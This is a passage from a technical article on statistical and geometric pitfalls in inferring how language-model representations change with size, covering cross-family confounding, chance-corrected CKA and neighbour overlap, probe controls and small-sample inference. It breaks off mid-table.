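# Inferring how internal representations change with model size from a few dissimilar models

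## What is measured, and what differs between two released models

A language model takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and released models have from under a billion to several hundred billion. To make its prediction, a model computes intermediate numbers, called its internal representations, and a growing number of researchers study how these change as models get larger. Most research groups cannot afford to train a series of large models for this purpose, so they download models that companies have already released, measure some property of the representations in each one, and plot it against parameter count.

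Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe does better on a model with 70 billion parameters (70B) than on an 8B model from another developer, and the researcher wants to know whether size caused the difference.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) ran this task on 20 models from five families (sets of models released under one name). Their error measure is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. Qwen2.5 72B had an error of 0.056. The curve they fitted to the newer Qwen3.5 family gives about 0.055 at 9B, an eighth of the size, and the OLMo-3 curve gives about 0.083 at 32B. No Qwen3.5 model lies more than 0.018 from its curve, so the Qwen3.5 9B model beats the OLMo-3 32B model even allowing for a gap that large. Yet within every family, the error fell as size increased.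 Size may well matter, but comparing models from two developers can hide its effect or even make it appear reversed.

### Inside a model, and how developers make one

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes one list of numbers per token, called an activation vector, revises it using the other tokens and the layer's own parameters, and passes it on. The length of this vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth. A researcher who "reads layer 20" saves the vectors that leave the twentieth layer while the model processes a prompt.

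Parameter count follows from width and depth. Most parameters sit in matrices whose sides grow with the width, so the count rises with the square of the width and in plain proportion to the depth. For a common design it is roughly

12 × depth × width²

plus the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors at the bottom of the stack and vectors into token scores at the top. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list the dimensions of eight model sizes that they trained on the same data. Their 6.9B model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The formula gives 6.44 billion, and so does the actual count without embeddings.

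Two models of different sizes can differ in width, depth, or both. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32 layers, but the 2.8B is narrower. Between Pythia 410M and 1.0B, the width doubles while the depth drops from 24 layers to 16. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B share a width of 5,120 but differ in depth, and Qwen2.5 7B has fewer layers than the 3B. The factor of 12 in the parameter estimate (12 × layers × width²) assumes that the feed-forward block in each layer is four times as wide as the activation vector, but this ratio also varies. In the Llama-style models of *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), it ranges from eight at 0.7B to under three at 3.8B.

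Developers train a model in two main stages, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes for Meta's Llama 3. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, match human preferences and do particular tasks well, such as writing code. A model released after pretraining alone is called a base model, and the post-trained version usually has a label such as "Instruct". During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, most about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so anyone can measure the same model at different points in training.

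### Three groups of claims

Claims about size and representations fall into three groups.

*Geometry* is the overall shape of the cloud of activation vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, ran twenty unrelated neutral sentences through twelve models of 1B to 8B and measured the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors in each model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average fell as parameter count rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82. But the twelve models are six base and instruct pairs, and only Llama appears at more than one size. The larger Llama model scored slightly higher than the smaller one (0.680 against 0.627), contrary to the trend.

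*Feature entanglement* is the overlap between directions that represent different concepts. Suppose the directions for anger and fear have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in a small model and 0.2 in a large one. A researcher might conclude that larger models separate the two concepts more, perhaps because wider layers require less superposition (storing more features than a layer has dimensions).

*Separability* is how well a probe tells two categories apart on examples it was not fitted to. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for whether a prompt comes from a test separate the two cases better as parameter count rises across four model families, and it treats size as a stronger factor than family.

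The usual score for separability is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for false statements gives three false ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false statement has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The same gain in AUROC removes a larger share of the remaining error when the score is already close to 1, and going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves it. Wu and Wei therefore plot one minus AUROC, which is the error quoted above.

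AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups of prompts, and it may not predict behaviour on a single prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six models reached AUROCs above 0.70 at their best layers. On the same prompts, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 between the probe scores and a judge's scores for whether the model voiced its awareness. Even a real effect of size on AUROC would not show that larger models act on the distinction more.

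For geometry, one common measure is effective rank, which counts how many directions a matrix uses in practice. It starts from the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the matrix's strength along each of its main directions. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, turn these into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

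pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

With four singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, every share is 0.25, the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. With singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6. Ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, since no singular value is zero. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank by its largest possible value, which is 4 here, giving 1 and 0.64.

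### What can differ between two models

The 70B and the 8B model in the opening question differ in parameter count, and probably in most of the following as well.

| Difference | How it can reach the measurement |
|---|---|
| Width | A longer vector gives a probe more numbers to fit and leaves more room between directions. |
| Depth | "The middle layer" or "layer 20" falls at a different stage of processing. |
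| Attention design | It governs how information from other tokens gets into the vector the researcher reads. |
| Tokenizer | It splits the same sentence differently, so the last token may cover different text. |
| Training data | More text on a subject can make the categories within it easier to tell apart. |
| Training tokens | Representations go on changing, so the longer-trained model is at a later stage. |
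| Learning rate | The size of each update affects how evenly a matrix uses its directions. |
| Batch size | Averaging each update over more text changes the effective rank of the weights. |
| Distillation | A small model trained to imitate a larger one can take over some of its distinctions. |
| Post-training | Tuning can sharpen or blur the very categories a probe looks for. |
| Chat template | The markers around a prompt change the context, and the probe may read one of them. |
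| Numerical precision | Rounding numbers to fewer bits shifts the activations. |

Several of these differences have effects as large as those researchers credit to size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 during its training. The 32B model's error was 0.103 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.072 in the released base model, so later training cut the error by 30% with no change in parameter count. The released 32B model's error is 35% lower than the released 7B model's (0.111).

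The evidence on effective rank comes from 108 small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, varying one setting after another. Larger batches raised effective rank, and weakening weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, lowered it. Among 28M-parameter models with nearly the same prediction loss, the highest effective rank was twice the lowest. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only across models trained under matched settings.

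Post-training can raise or lower a probe's AUROC, depending on the model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best probe AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.595 in the base model to 0.718 in the instruct version, while on Gemma 3 1B it fell from 0.761 to 0.680. Any comparison of a base model with an instruct model can therefore include a shift of roughly this size in either direction.

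Some small models are trained with help from larger ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) attributes the strength of its lightweight models, including the 8B, to strong-to-weak distillation, and Meta used its 405B Llama to improve the smaller ones during post-training. A much larger model therefore helped shape the representations that a probe measures in such an 8B model. This would tend to shrink the gap between sizes, though by how much is unclear.

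The remaining differences come from the researcher's own set-up and are easy to overlook. One of Wu and Wei's two probe designs reads a single chat-template token that comes after the statement. Precision can also vary with size, because large models need more memory. The scaling comparison in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses LLaMA 7B and 13B in their native precision, but 33B and 65B rounded to 8-bit integers. Jeong tested how such rounding changes the pattern of similarities between 20 emotion directions, keeping the model and procedure fixed. The patterns before and after rounding had a rank correlation of only 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 in Mistral 7B. This evidence comes from only two models, but it makes a trend hard to trust when precision changes partway through.

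### The causal question

What would the measurement be if only size changed? Write M(N, r) for the measurement on a model with N parameters trained by recipe r, averaged over the random choices in training. The recipe covers the data, the training settings and everything else in the table apart from width and depth. If developer A made the 70B model and developer B the 8B one, the observed difference splits in two:

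M(70B, A) − M(8B, B) = [M(70B, A) − M(8B, A)] + [M(8B, A) − M(8B, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of size under A's recipe, and the second is the difference between the recipes at 8B. Both contain M(8B, A), the measurement on a model that A may never have trained. Without that measurement, or a good estimate of it, we cannot split the total into these two parts.

Wu and Wei's curves can be used to roughly separate the effects of size and recipe when comparing OLMo-3 32B with Qwen3.5 9B. The observed error is about 0.03 higher for OLMo-3 32B. No 9B OLMo-3 exists, but the OLMo-3 curve gives an error of about 0.104 at that size. On this estimate, OLMo-3 32B's larger size lowers its error by about 0.02, and its recipe raises it by about 0.05. The estimate depends on a curve drawn through only two OLMo-3 models and assumes that those two share a recipe.

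The effect of size also depends on which recipe is held fixed. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by 24% along the Qwen3.5 curve and by 14% along the Qwen2.5 curve, so there may be no single size effect to estimate.

### Why "only size" needs a convention

Even a researcher with an unlimited budget could not change size and leave everything else alone, because some settings have no neutral value.

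A model's size depends on which parameters are counted. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding tables, which make up roughly 50 million of the 70 million parameters in their smallest model. Wu and Wei count all parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have both a total and an active count. Wu and Wei probed one such model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has 35B parameters in total and 3B active. Its error was 0.044, which falls between the values that the curve for the ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives at 35B parameters (0.028) and at 3B (0.089).

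Learning rate also varies with model size, because developers usually lower it for larger models. Meta's peak learning rate falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 8B to 8 × 10⁻⁵ at 405B. Pythia keeps data order and batch size fixed across sizes, but its learning rate falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Training models with "the same learning rate" can mean using the same value at every size or the best value for each size, which are different experiments.

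The most important choice is how much text to train each model on. One option is to train every size on the same number of tokens. Pythia does this with about 300 billion tokens per model, or about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B. Another option is to keep the number of tokens per parameter the same, so smaller models train on much less text. Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. At that ratio an 8B model would train on about 300 billion tokens, but Meta trained its 8B model on about 15 trillion. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so the same number of tokens would hold about a quarter more text for Llama 3.

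The estimated effect of size can depend on which convention is used. Wu and Wei found that probe error fell as pretraining went on, at both OLMo-3 sizes. If that holds generally, a small model stopped early to keep tokens per parameter constant will have higher probe error than one trained on the full amount, so the effect of size will look larger under equal tokens per parameter than under equal tokens.

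## How width and depth change the measurements themselves

A score can rise with model size even if the models have learned nothing different, because larger models are usually wider and deeper, and the usual measures depend mathematically on both width and depth. This effect would remain even if one developer had trained every size on the same data with the same settings.

The effect is clearest in representational similarity scores, which compare two models' activations on the same inputs. A similar effect occurs with probes, but it requires different controls.

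### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose n inputs pass through two models. Stack the vectors from the first model into a matrix X with n rows and d_x columns, and those from the second into Y with n rows and d_y columns, then subtract each column's mean. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Divided by n − 1, the matrix XᵀY contains the covariance between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. CKA is 1 when the two clouds of points match after a rotation and a uniform rescaling, and 0 when all those covariances are zero.

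Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) ignores distances and looks only at which inputs lie close together. For each input i, find the k inputs with the closest vectors in each model, and call these sets N_X(i) and N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10 and three shared neighbours on average, it is 0.3.

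### Chance similarity rises with width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated what each measure gives for two unrelated representations. For CKA they assumed isotropic data, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The true covariance between any coordinate of X and any coordinate of Y is then zero. In a sample of n inputs it is never exactly zero, though, and its average square is 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over all d_x × d_y pairs of coordinates. Squares cannot cancel, so the sum, called the null interaction energy, has an expected value of

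d_x × d_y / (n − 1)

CKA divides this by the two self-similarity terms. When both models have width d, those terms multiply to about d(n + d)/(n − 1), which leaves

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the measured similarity between two unrelated models is 0.33 when both have width 512 and 0.83 when both have width 5,120. Similarity therefore more than doubles between these widths even though the models are unrelated.

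The effect also occurs when the two representations really are similar. If they share a component that would give them a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the same approximation gives a CKA of (0.25n + d)/(n + d).

| Width | CKA of unrelated data | CKA when the true value is 0.25 | The same after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
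| 5,120 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

The last column is the score minus the chance value, divided by one minus the chance value. In this idealised case, this equals the true similarity at every width.

By contrast, the neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on width. Two random lists of k neighbours, drawn from the n − 1 other inputs, share k²/(n − 1) members on average, so chance mKNN is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

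Real activations show a smaller effect than the isotropic example, because most of their variance lies along relatively few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the chance value for any pair of representations:

chance CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, is another count of the directions a model uses. It equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions. Four equal variances give 4, and variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. Two models of width 5,120 with participation ratios of 50 have a chance CKA of about 0.05 rather than 0.83. Chance CKA therefore depends on how many directions the models use, and width only limits that number.

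The effect still exists in trained networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families on the same 1,024 images, the chance threshold rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88). Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models with vision models. Each doubling of parameters raised CKA by 0.024 and its chance threshold by 0.0063, so chance might explain about a quarter of the rise in CKA.

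### More layers give chance more opportunities

Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Many therefore score every pair of layers and report the highest value. Two models with L_A and L_B layers have M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the highest of M chance scores tends to grow with M. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on its expected value:

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

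Here μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. A 24-layer model forms 288 layer pairs with a 12-layer model and 1,920 with an 80-layer model. The square root of log M goes from 2.38 to 2.75, so the allowance above μ grows by only 16%. The actual inflation may be even smaller because adjacent layers contain similar vectors, so the 1,920 scores are correlated and behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

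Gröger and colleagues simulated models with random numbers in place of activations and found that the maximum CKA across layer pairs was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum removed only part of this increase, so the correction also has to account for the search across pairs.

### Calibration by shuffling

The formula d/(n + d) holds only for idealised data, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the activations themselves:

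1. Compute the score that the study will report, for example the highest CKA over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each vector from model A is paired with model B's vector for some other input. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Recompute the reported score, including the search over layers. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real score and the shuffled ones together, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
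5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

Shuffling destroys the correspondence between inputs but changes nothing else, so each model keeps its width, depth and uneven spread of variance. Gröger and colleagues also fed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated, untrained networks. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero.

The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, a plain shuffle breaks up the templates as well as the pairing, and the threshold will be wrong. In that case, the shuffle has to preserve the groups, for instance by moving prompts only within their own template.

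### What happened to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even on text and on images, are converging towards one shared representation of reality. To test this, Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, then measured neighbour overlap. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with the vision models. However, the language models came from several families, and Huh and colleagues ordered them by performance, not by parameter count, so even a flawless measure could not have separated the effect of size from the effect of how each family was built and trained.

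Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one cloud of points fits the other after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so text and image models do share some structure. But there was much weaker evidence that their overall geometry becomes more similar as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

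This correction weakens the original case less than it might seem to. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues had reported only a weak trend for CKA and relied on neighbour overlap.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that as capacity grows, models come to share relations between inputs at every scale, from local to global, but share the distances much less. CKA differs from mKNN both in covering all the inputs and in depending on exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all inputs into one network. The share of links that two models' trees have in common reflects global structure without depending on exact distances. After calibration, this overlap still grows with model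 capacity, much as mKNN does. The paper then gives less weight to shared links whose lengths differ between the models, and does the same for shared neighbours. Both trends become flatter as this requirement gets stricter.

Shi and colleagues replied a month later that the spanning tree captures less global structure than it appears to. The tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the tree links that the vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap at k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size.

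Their objection to the calibrated CKA result matters more for anyone who wants to use the method. Chance mKNN is the same for every layer, but chance CKA is high in layers that use many directions and low in others. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.40 where chance would give 0.10, while some other layer pair has a chance level of 0.30. Calibrating the maximum sets the threshold near 0.30, and the result is 0.14. Those same layers, calibrated on their own, would give 0.33. If the highest chance level in the network rises quickly with size, this procedure can erase a real trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA within four families:

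| Family | Sizes | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. That supports their explanation, but two other results complicate it. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, normalising the vectors differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the mKNN trend from 0.84 to −0.92. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. Whether global geometry converges is still open, and the answer can depend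 on which layer and normalisation a researcher chooses.

The neighbour result also depends on the size of the candidate pool. Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and enlarged the pool from 1,024 to 15 million. Overlap between a language and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlap between models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a pool of a million, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the pool. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 form a coarse group, perhaps "other pictures of cars", while ten out of a million form a much finer one. Shi and colleagues agree that this difference explains at least part of the fall. This evidence suggests that the shared structure that grows with capability is coarse.

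Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models show less alignment than the older trend predicts from their scores on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between neighbour overlap and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, before and after calibration. The correlation was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean text seems to matter more than long text. Neighbour overlap did not correlate significantly with accuracy on mathematics problems. The same models can show a weak or a strong trend depending on the inputs and on the benchmark used to rank them.

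Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critiques, but Koepke and colleagues thank Huh's coauthor Phillip Isola for discussing their disagreements.

### What extra width does to a probe

A linear probe assigns one weight to each coordinate of the activation vector, so a wider model gives it more weights to fit. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how much freedom that is. Take N points in d dimensions, with no unlucky alignments among them, and label each one positive or negative at random. The share of all possible labellings that some flat boundary through the origin separates perfectly is

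2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The share is 1 when N is at most d, and exactly one half when N is 2d. With 1,024 examples, a probe on a model of width 512 can perfectly fit half of all labellings, including meaningless ones. At width 450 it can fit fewer than one in 10,000, and at width 5,120 it can fit every one. A probe's score on its own training examples therefore says almost nothing about a wide model.

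Scoring the probe on held-out examples solves this problem. If the labels are coin flips, the labels of new examples are unrelated to anything the probe has fitted, so its expected AUROC on them is 0.5 at any width. Width can still affect held-out scores when the labels are real.

Real labels can become easier to read with a linear probe in a wider network, even if the network has learned nothing about them. For example, a category might be positive when two binary features, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, are equal. No linear probe on the two features does better than an AUROC of 0.5. But if the network also has two untrained units with fixed weights, one computing max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂), their sum is 2 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one. A linear probe can then separate the cases perfectly, including new examples. A layer with many random units is likely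 to contain combinations that work nearly as well, and this becomes more likely as the number of units grows.

Greater width can also lower the score. Suppose two categories differ by two standard deviations along one direction, and all other directions contain only noise of the same size. The best possible AUROC is 0.92. A probe built from the difference between the category averages, each estimated from 200 examples, reaches about 0.83 at width 512 and 0.65 at width 5,120, because it picks up a little noise from every extra coordinate. Real activations are less noisy than this, for the same reason that chance CKA is lower in practice, and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) also helps. Either effect could be present in a trend in AUROC across widths, and the trend's direction is not enough to tell which.

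### Three controls for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses memorisation with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by recognising the words and remembering their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For statements about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same cities. If the control score rises with width as fast as the real score does, the extra width may only have made memorising easier. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would not detect this, because nothing the probe memorised would help it on new examples.

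An untrained-model baseline controls for random expansion. The researcher fits the same probe to a network with the same width, depth and tokenizer but randomly initialised weights. The AUROC the probe reaches on this network cannot result from training the network. Each model size needs its own baseline, because one from the smallest model cannot show how much width alone would raise the score. Herbst and colleagues apply the same idea to similarity scores, using randomly initialised models as one of their reference points.

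Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression, using one bit per label for two equally common categories. Both sides fit a probe to that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, then refit on everything sent so far and repeat. A label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and one bit if the probability was 0.5.

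Encoding 400 balanced binary labels without the activations takes 400 bits. Probes on two models may reach the same AUROC, one after 50 examples and the other after 300, and the second has the longer code. Code length therefore increases with the number of examples a probe needs to find the right direction in a wide representation. It does not show whether training produced that direction, so the untrained baseline is still needed.

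### The best layer out of many

Depth affects probes through the same kind of search that inflates similarity scores. A researcher often fits a probe at every layer and reports the best one, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. If no layer contains any information about the category, held-out AUROC still varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

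for n₁ positive and n₀ negative test examples. With 200 of each, that is 0.029.

If the layers were independent and the researcher took the largest deviation from 0.5 in either direction, the median of that deviation would be 0.06 over 18 layers (the depth of Gemma 2B) and 0.08 over 80 layers (the depth of Llama 3 70B). A plot would show the larger model ahead by nearly 0.02, even though there was nothing to detect in either. With only 25 test examples per category, the medians would be 0.17 and 0.22.

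Real layers are far from independent, so the deviations and the gap between the models are smaller. The gap also shrinks when the category is easy to read, since AUROC varies less near 1 than near 0.5. On a few hundred examples, an artefact of this kind could explain a good part of a rise from 0.56 to 0.60, but not a rise from 0.6 to 0.9.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its AUROC on another. A researcher with too few examples for that can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search over layers many times, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from shuffled labels, as Gröger and colleagues do for similarity. Deeper models have a further advantage that neither method removes. If a category is easiest to read at one particular stage of processing, a model with 80 layers is more likely than one with 18 to have a layer close to that stage.

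## What a few models from different families can show statistically

A researcher who corrects every score for width and depth can still draw the wrong conclusion from the plot, because the large and small models may come from different developers.

### A trend made by two families

Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.65 on family A at 1B, 3B and 7B, and 0.80 on family B at 14B, 32B and 70B. Within each family, AUROC does not change with size. Across all six models, however, it correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of parameter count, and the fitted line rises by 0.10 for every tenfold increase in size. The p-value is 0.03, so six independent models with no real trend would show a correlation this strong only 3% of the time.

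Model family is a confounder here because family B has larger models and also scores higher for some reason other than size. A researcher who fits one line through all six points attributes the whole difference to size.

The pooled trend can have the opposite sign to the trend inside each family. If family A's scores were instead 0.67, 0.65 and 0.63, and family B's were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, larger models would score lower in both families, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.73. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Simpson's paradox can also hide a real benefit of size, as in the comparison of OLMo-3 32B with Qwen3.5 9B.

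### How little a small sample can show

Even without confounding, a handful of models gives weak evidence. The table shows how strong a correlation must be to reach p < 0.05, and how often scores unrelated to model size would, by chance, rise with every increase in size or fall with every increase.

| Models | Correlation needed | Chance of a perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 in 12 |
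| 5 | 0.88 | 1 in 60 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1 in 360 |
| 15 | 0.51 | about 1 in 650 billion |

Three models can fall in six possible orders, and two of these are a steady rise or a steady fall, so seeing one has a one in three chance of being produced by random ordering and is very weak evidence of a trend with size. With four models, a two-sided rank correlation test cannot give p < 0.05, because a perfect order in either direction occurs by chance one time in twelve.

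Small samples also give imprecise estimates. A correlation of 0.90 across five models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.99. If the true correlation is 0.5, most studies of five models will not detect a significant correlation, and any significant estimate will be at least 0.88.

Several short series can give stronger evidence of a trend than one. If three independent families have three sizes each, a measure would rise with size in all three families, or fall in all three, by chance only 1 time in 108.

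More prompts do not solve the problem. At a given size, the variance of a model's score around the trend is

σ²(models) + σ²(prompts) / m

where m is the number of prompts. The first term covers everything that makes two models of the same size differ, including the recipe and the seed. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.75 has a sampling error of about 0.015, so the total standard deviation is 0.052. With 100,000 prompts it is 0.050. The researcher has measured the same six models more precisely but still has six models. Entering every prompt as a separate row in the regression would give thousands of rows and a tiny p-value, because the calculation would treat repeated measurements of one model as new models.

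### Related models are not independent

Biologists encountered this problem when comparing species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) described a "worst case" of 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that changed independently. A regression across all 40 species showed a significant relationship, although there was none within either group. The two groups differed by chance on both traits, so the regression in effect fitted a line to two points, which is always possible. He estimated that the data held closer to three independent points than to 40. Rank correlation helped little (its p-value was just under 0.065), and choosing species at random doesn't help either, since every choice comes from the same two groups. The constructed example with families A and B has the same structure.

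Sibling language models do resemble each other. Some of the evidence comes from LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. If two judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 for 21 combinations of judge model and prompt, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a value of 3.51 for ten judges and finds that family alone does not explain their shared errors. Models from different developers therefore also have something in common, perhaps because they learn from much of the same web text.

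These figures do not apply directly to a plot of AUROC against size, because they concern mistakes on the same items and the formula is for an average, whereas the researcher wants a slope. Similarity within a family can help in estimating a slope. If two models from the same family each deviate from the trend with variance σ², and their deviations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance for two unrelated models. A shared recipe therefore makes comparisons within a family more reliable, though it makes comparisons between families less reliable.

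*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) shows how much results can depend on whether models or developers are treated as the independent units. The paper measures how often 25 judge models changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. The judges came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Treating all 25 as independent made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63. When the judges were grouped by developer, only two of the four tasks, rather than all four, showed an effect clearly above the paper's threshold for practical importance. The paper also withdraws a claim from an earlier version that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. That claim was based on three models from one developer.

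### Emotion geometry in twelve small models

Jeong's twelve models illustrate several of these problems. The table gives the average cosine similarity between unrelated neutral sentences, which had a rank correlation of −0.82 with model size.

| Model | Size | Width | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 1,152 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 2,048 | 0.854 | 0.808 |
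| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 3,072 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 4,096 | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4,096 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

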